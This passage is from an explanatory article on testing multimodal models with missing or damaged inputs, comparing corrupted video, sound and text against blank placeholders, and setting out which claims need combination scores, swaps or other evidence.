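The evidence for video is weaker. Kang and colleagues report that damaged video was more harmful than missing video in all 14 models, by an average of 1.9 points. But heavy noise, the most harmful visual damage on average, gave a lower score than blank frames in only five of the models, and in one of those by only 0.01 points. Kang and colleagues don't explain how their average fits with these accuracies. For text, both sets of results show that damaged text was better than none.

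With 273 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points, so differences for single models mean little. Some results are also odd, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 73.6% with heavy visual noise but 77.8% when the questions had also lost 70% of their words. The result for sound is more convincing because it recurs in most of the models, although they all answered the same questions.

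Kang and colleagues also checked whether the damage had made the questions unanswerable. They kept only cases in which the original answer was still defensible and compared models with people. The most harmful visual damage lowered the models' accuracy by 11.0 points and people's by 2.2. The damaged inputs therefore still contained most of the necessary information, but the models failed to use it.

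A developer who expects faulty sensors should add damaged inputs to the combination test. If the classifier scores worse with a damaged soundtrack than with silence, a system that can detect the damage might do better by discarding the soundtrack. However, blank frames and silence are placeholders for missing inputs, so this comparison depends on how well the classifier handles them.

### Which claims need more than combination scores

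A combination table measures how a model performs on a given test set with given placeholders. If those placeholders match the ones the deployed system will supply, the placeholder objection hardly matters for predicting performance. For example, if a camera suddenly fails and sends black frames, they will disrupt the model's predictions in use just as they did in the test. The objection matters when someone uses the same scores to explain why the model fails, or to predict what will happen with different patients or faults.

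| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model works when this camera fails and sends black frames | Combination scores with black frames as the placeholder |
| The remaining inputs contain information that the model fails to use | Combination scores and a reference classifier trained on those inputs |
| The model uses the content of the image when it has one | Swaps with the same and the opposite label |
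| The model works for patients who never had the scan | Scores on patients who never had it |
| The model works when the microphone is faulty | Scores on recordings with realistic damage |

Swaps can't replace the combination test either. They show whether a model's answers depend on the image it is given, but not how well it would perform without one. Qwen3-VL-32B used the X-rays, yet it could still reproduce most of its correct answers with no image. Another model could also use the image but give useless answers without it. Once the combination scores and a reference classifier point to hidden dependence, swaps can help show whether the model needs the dominant modality's content or performs poorly because of the placeholder that replaces it.
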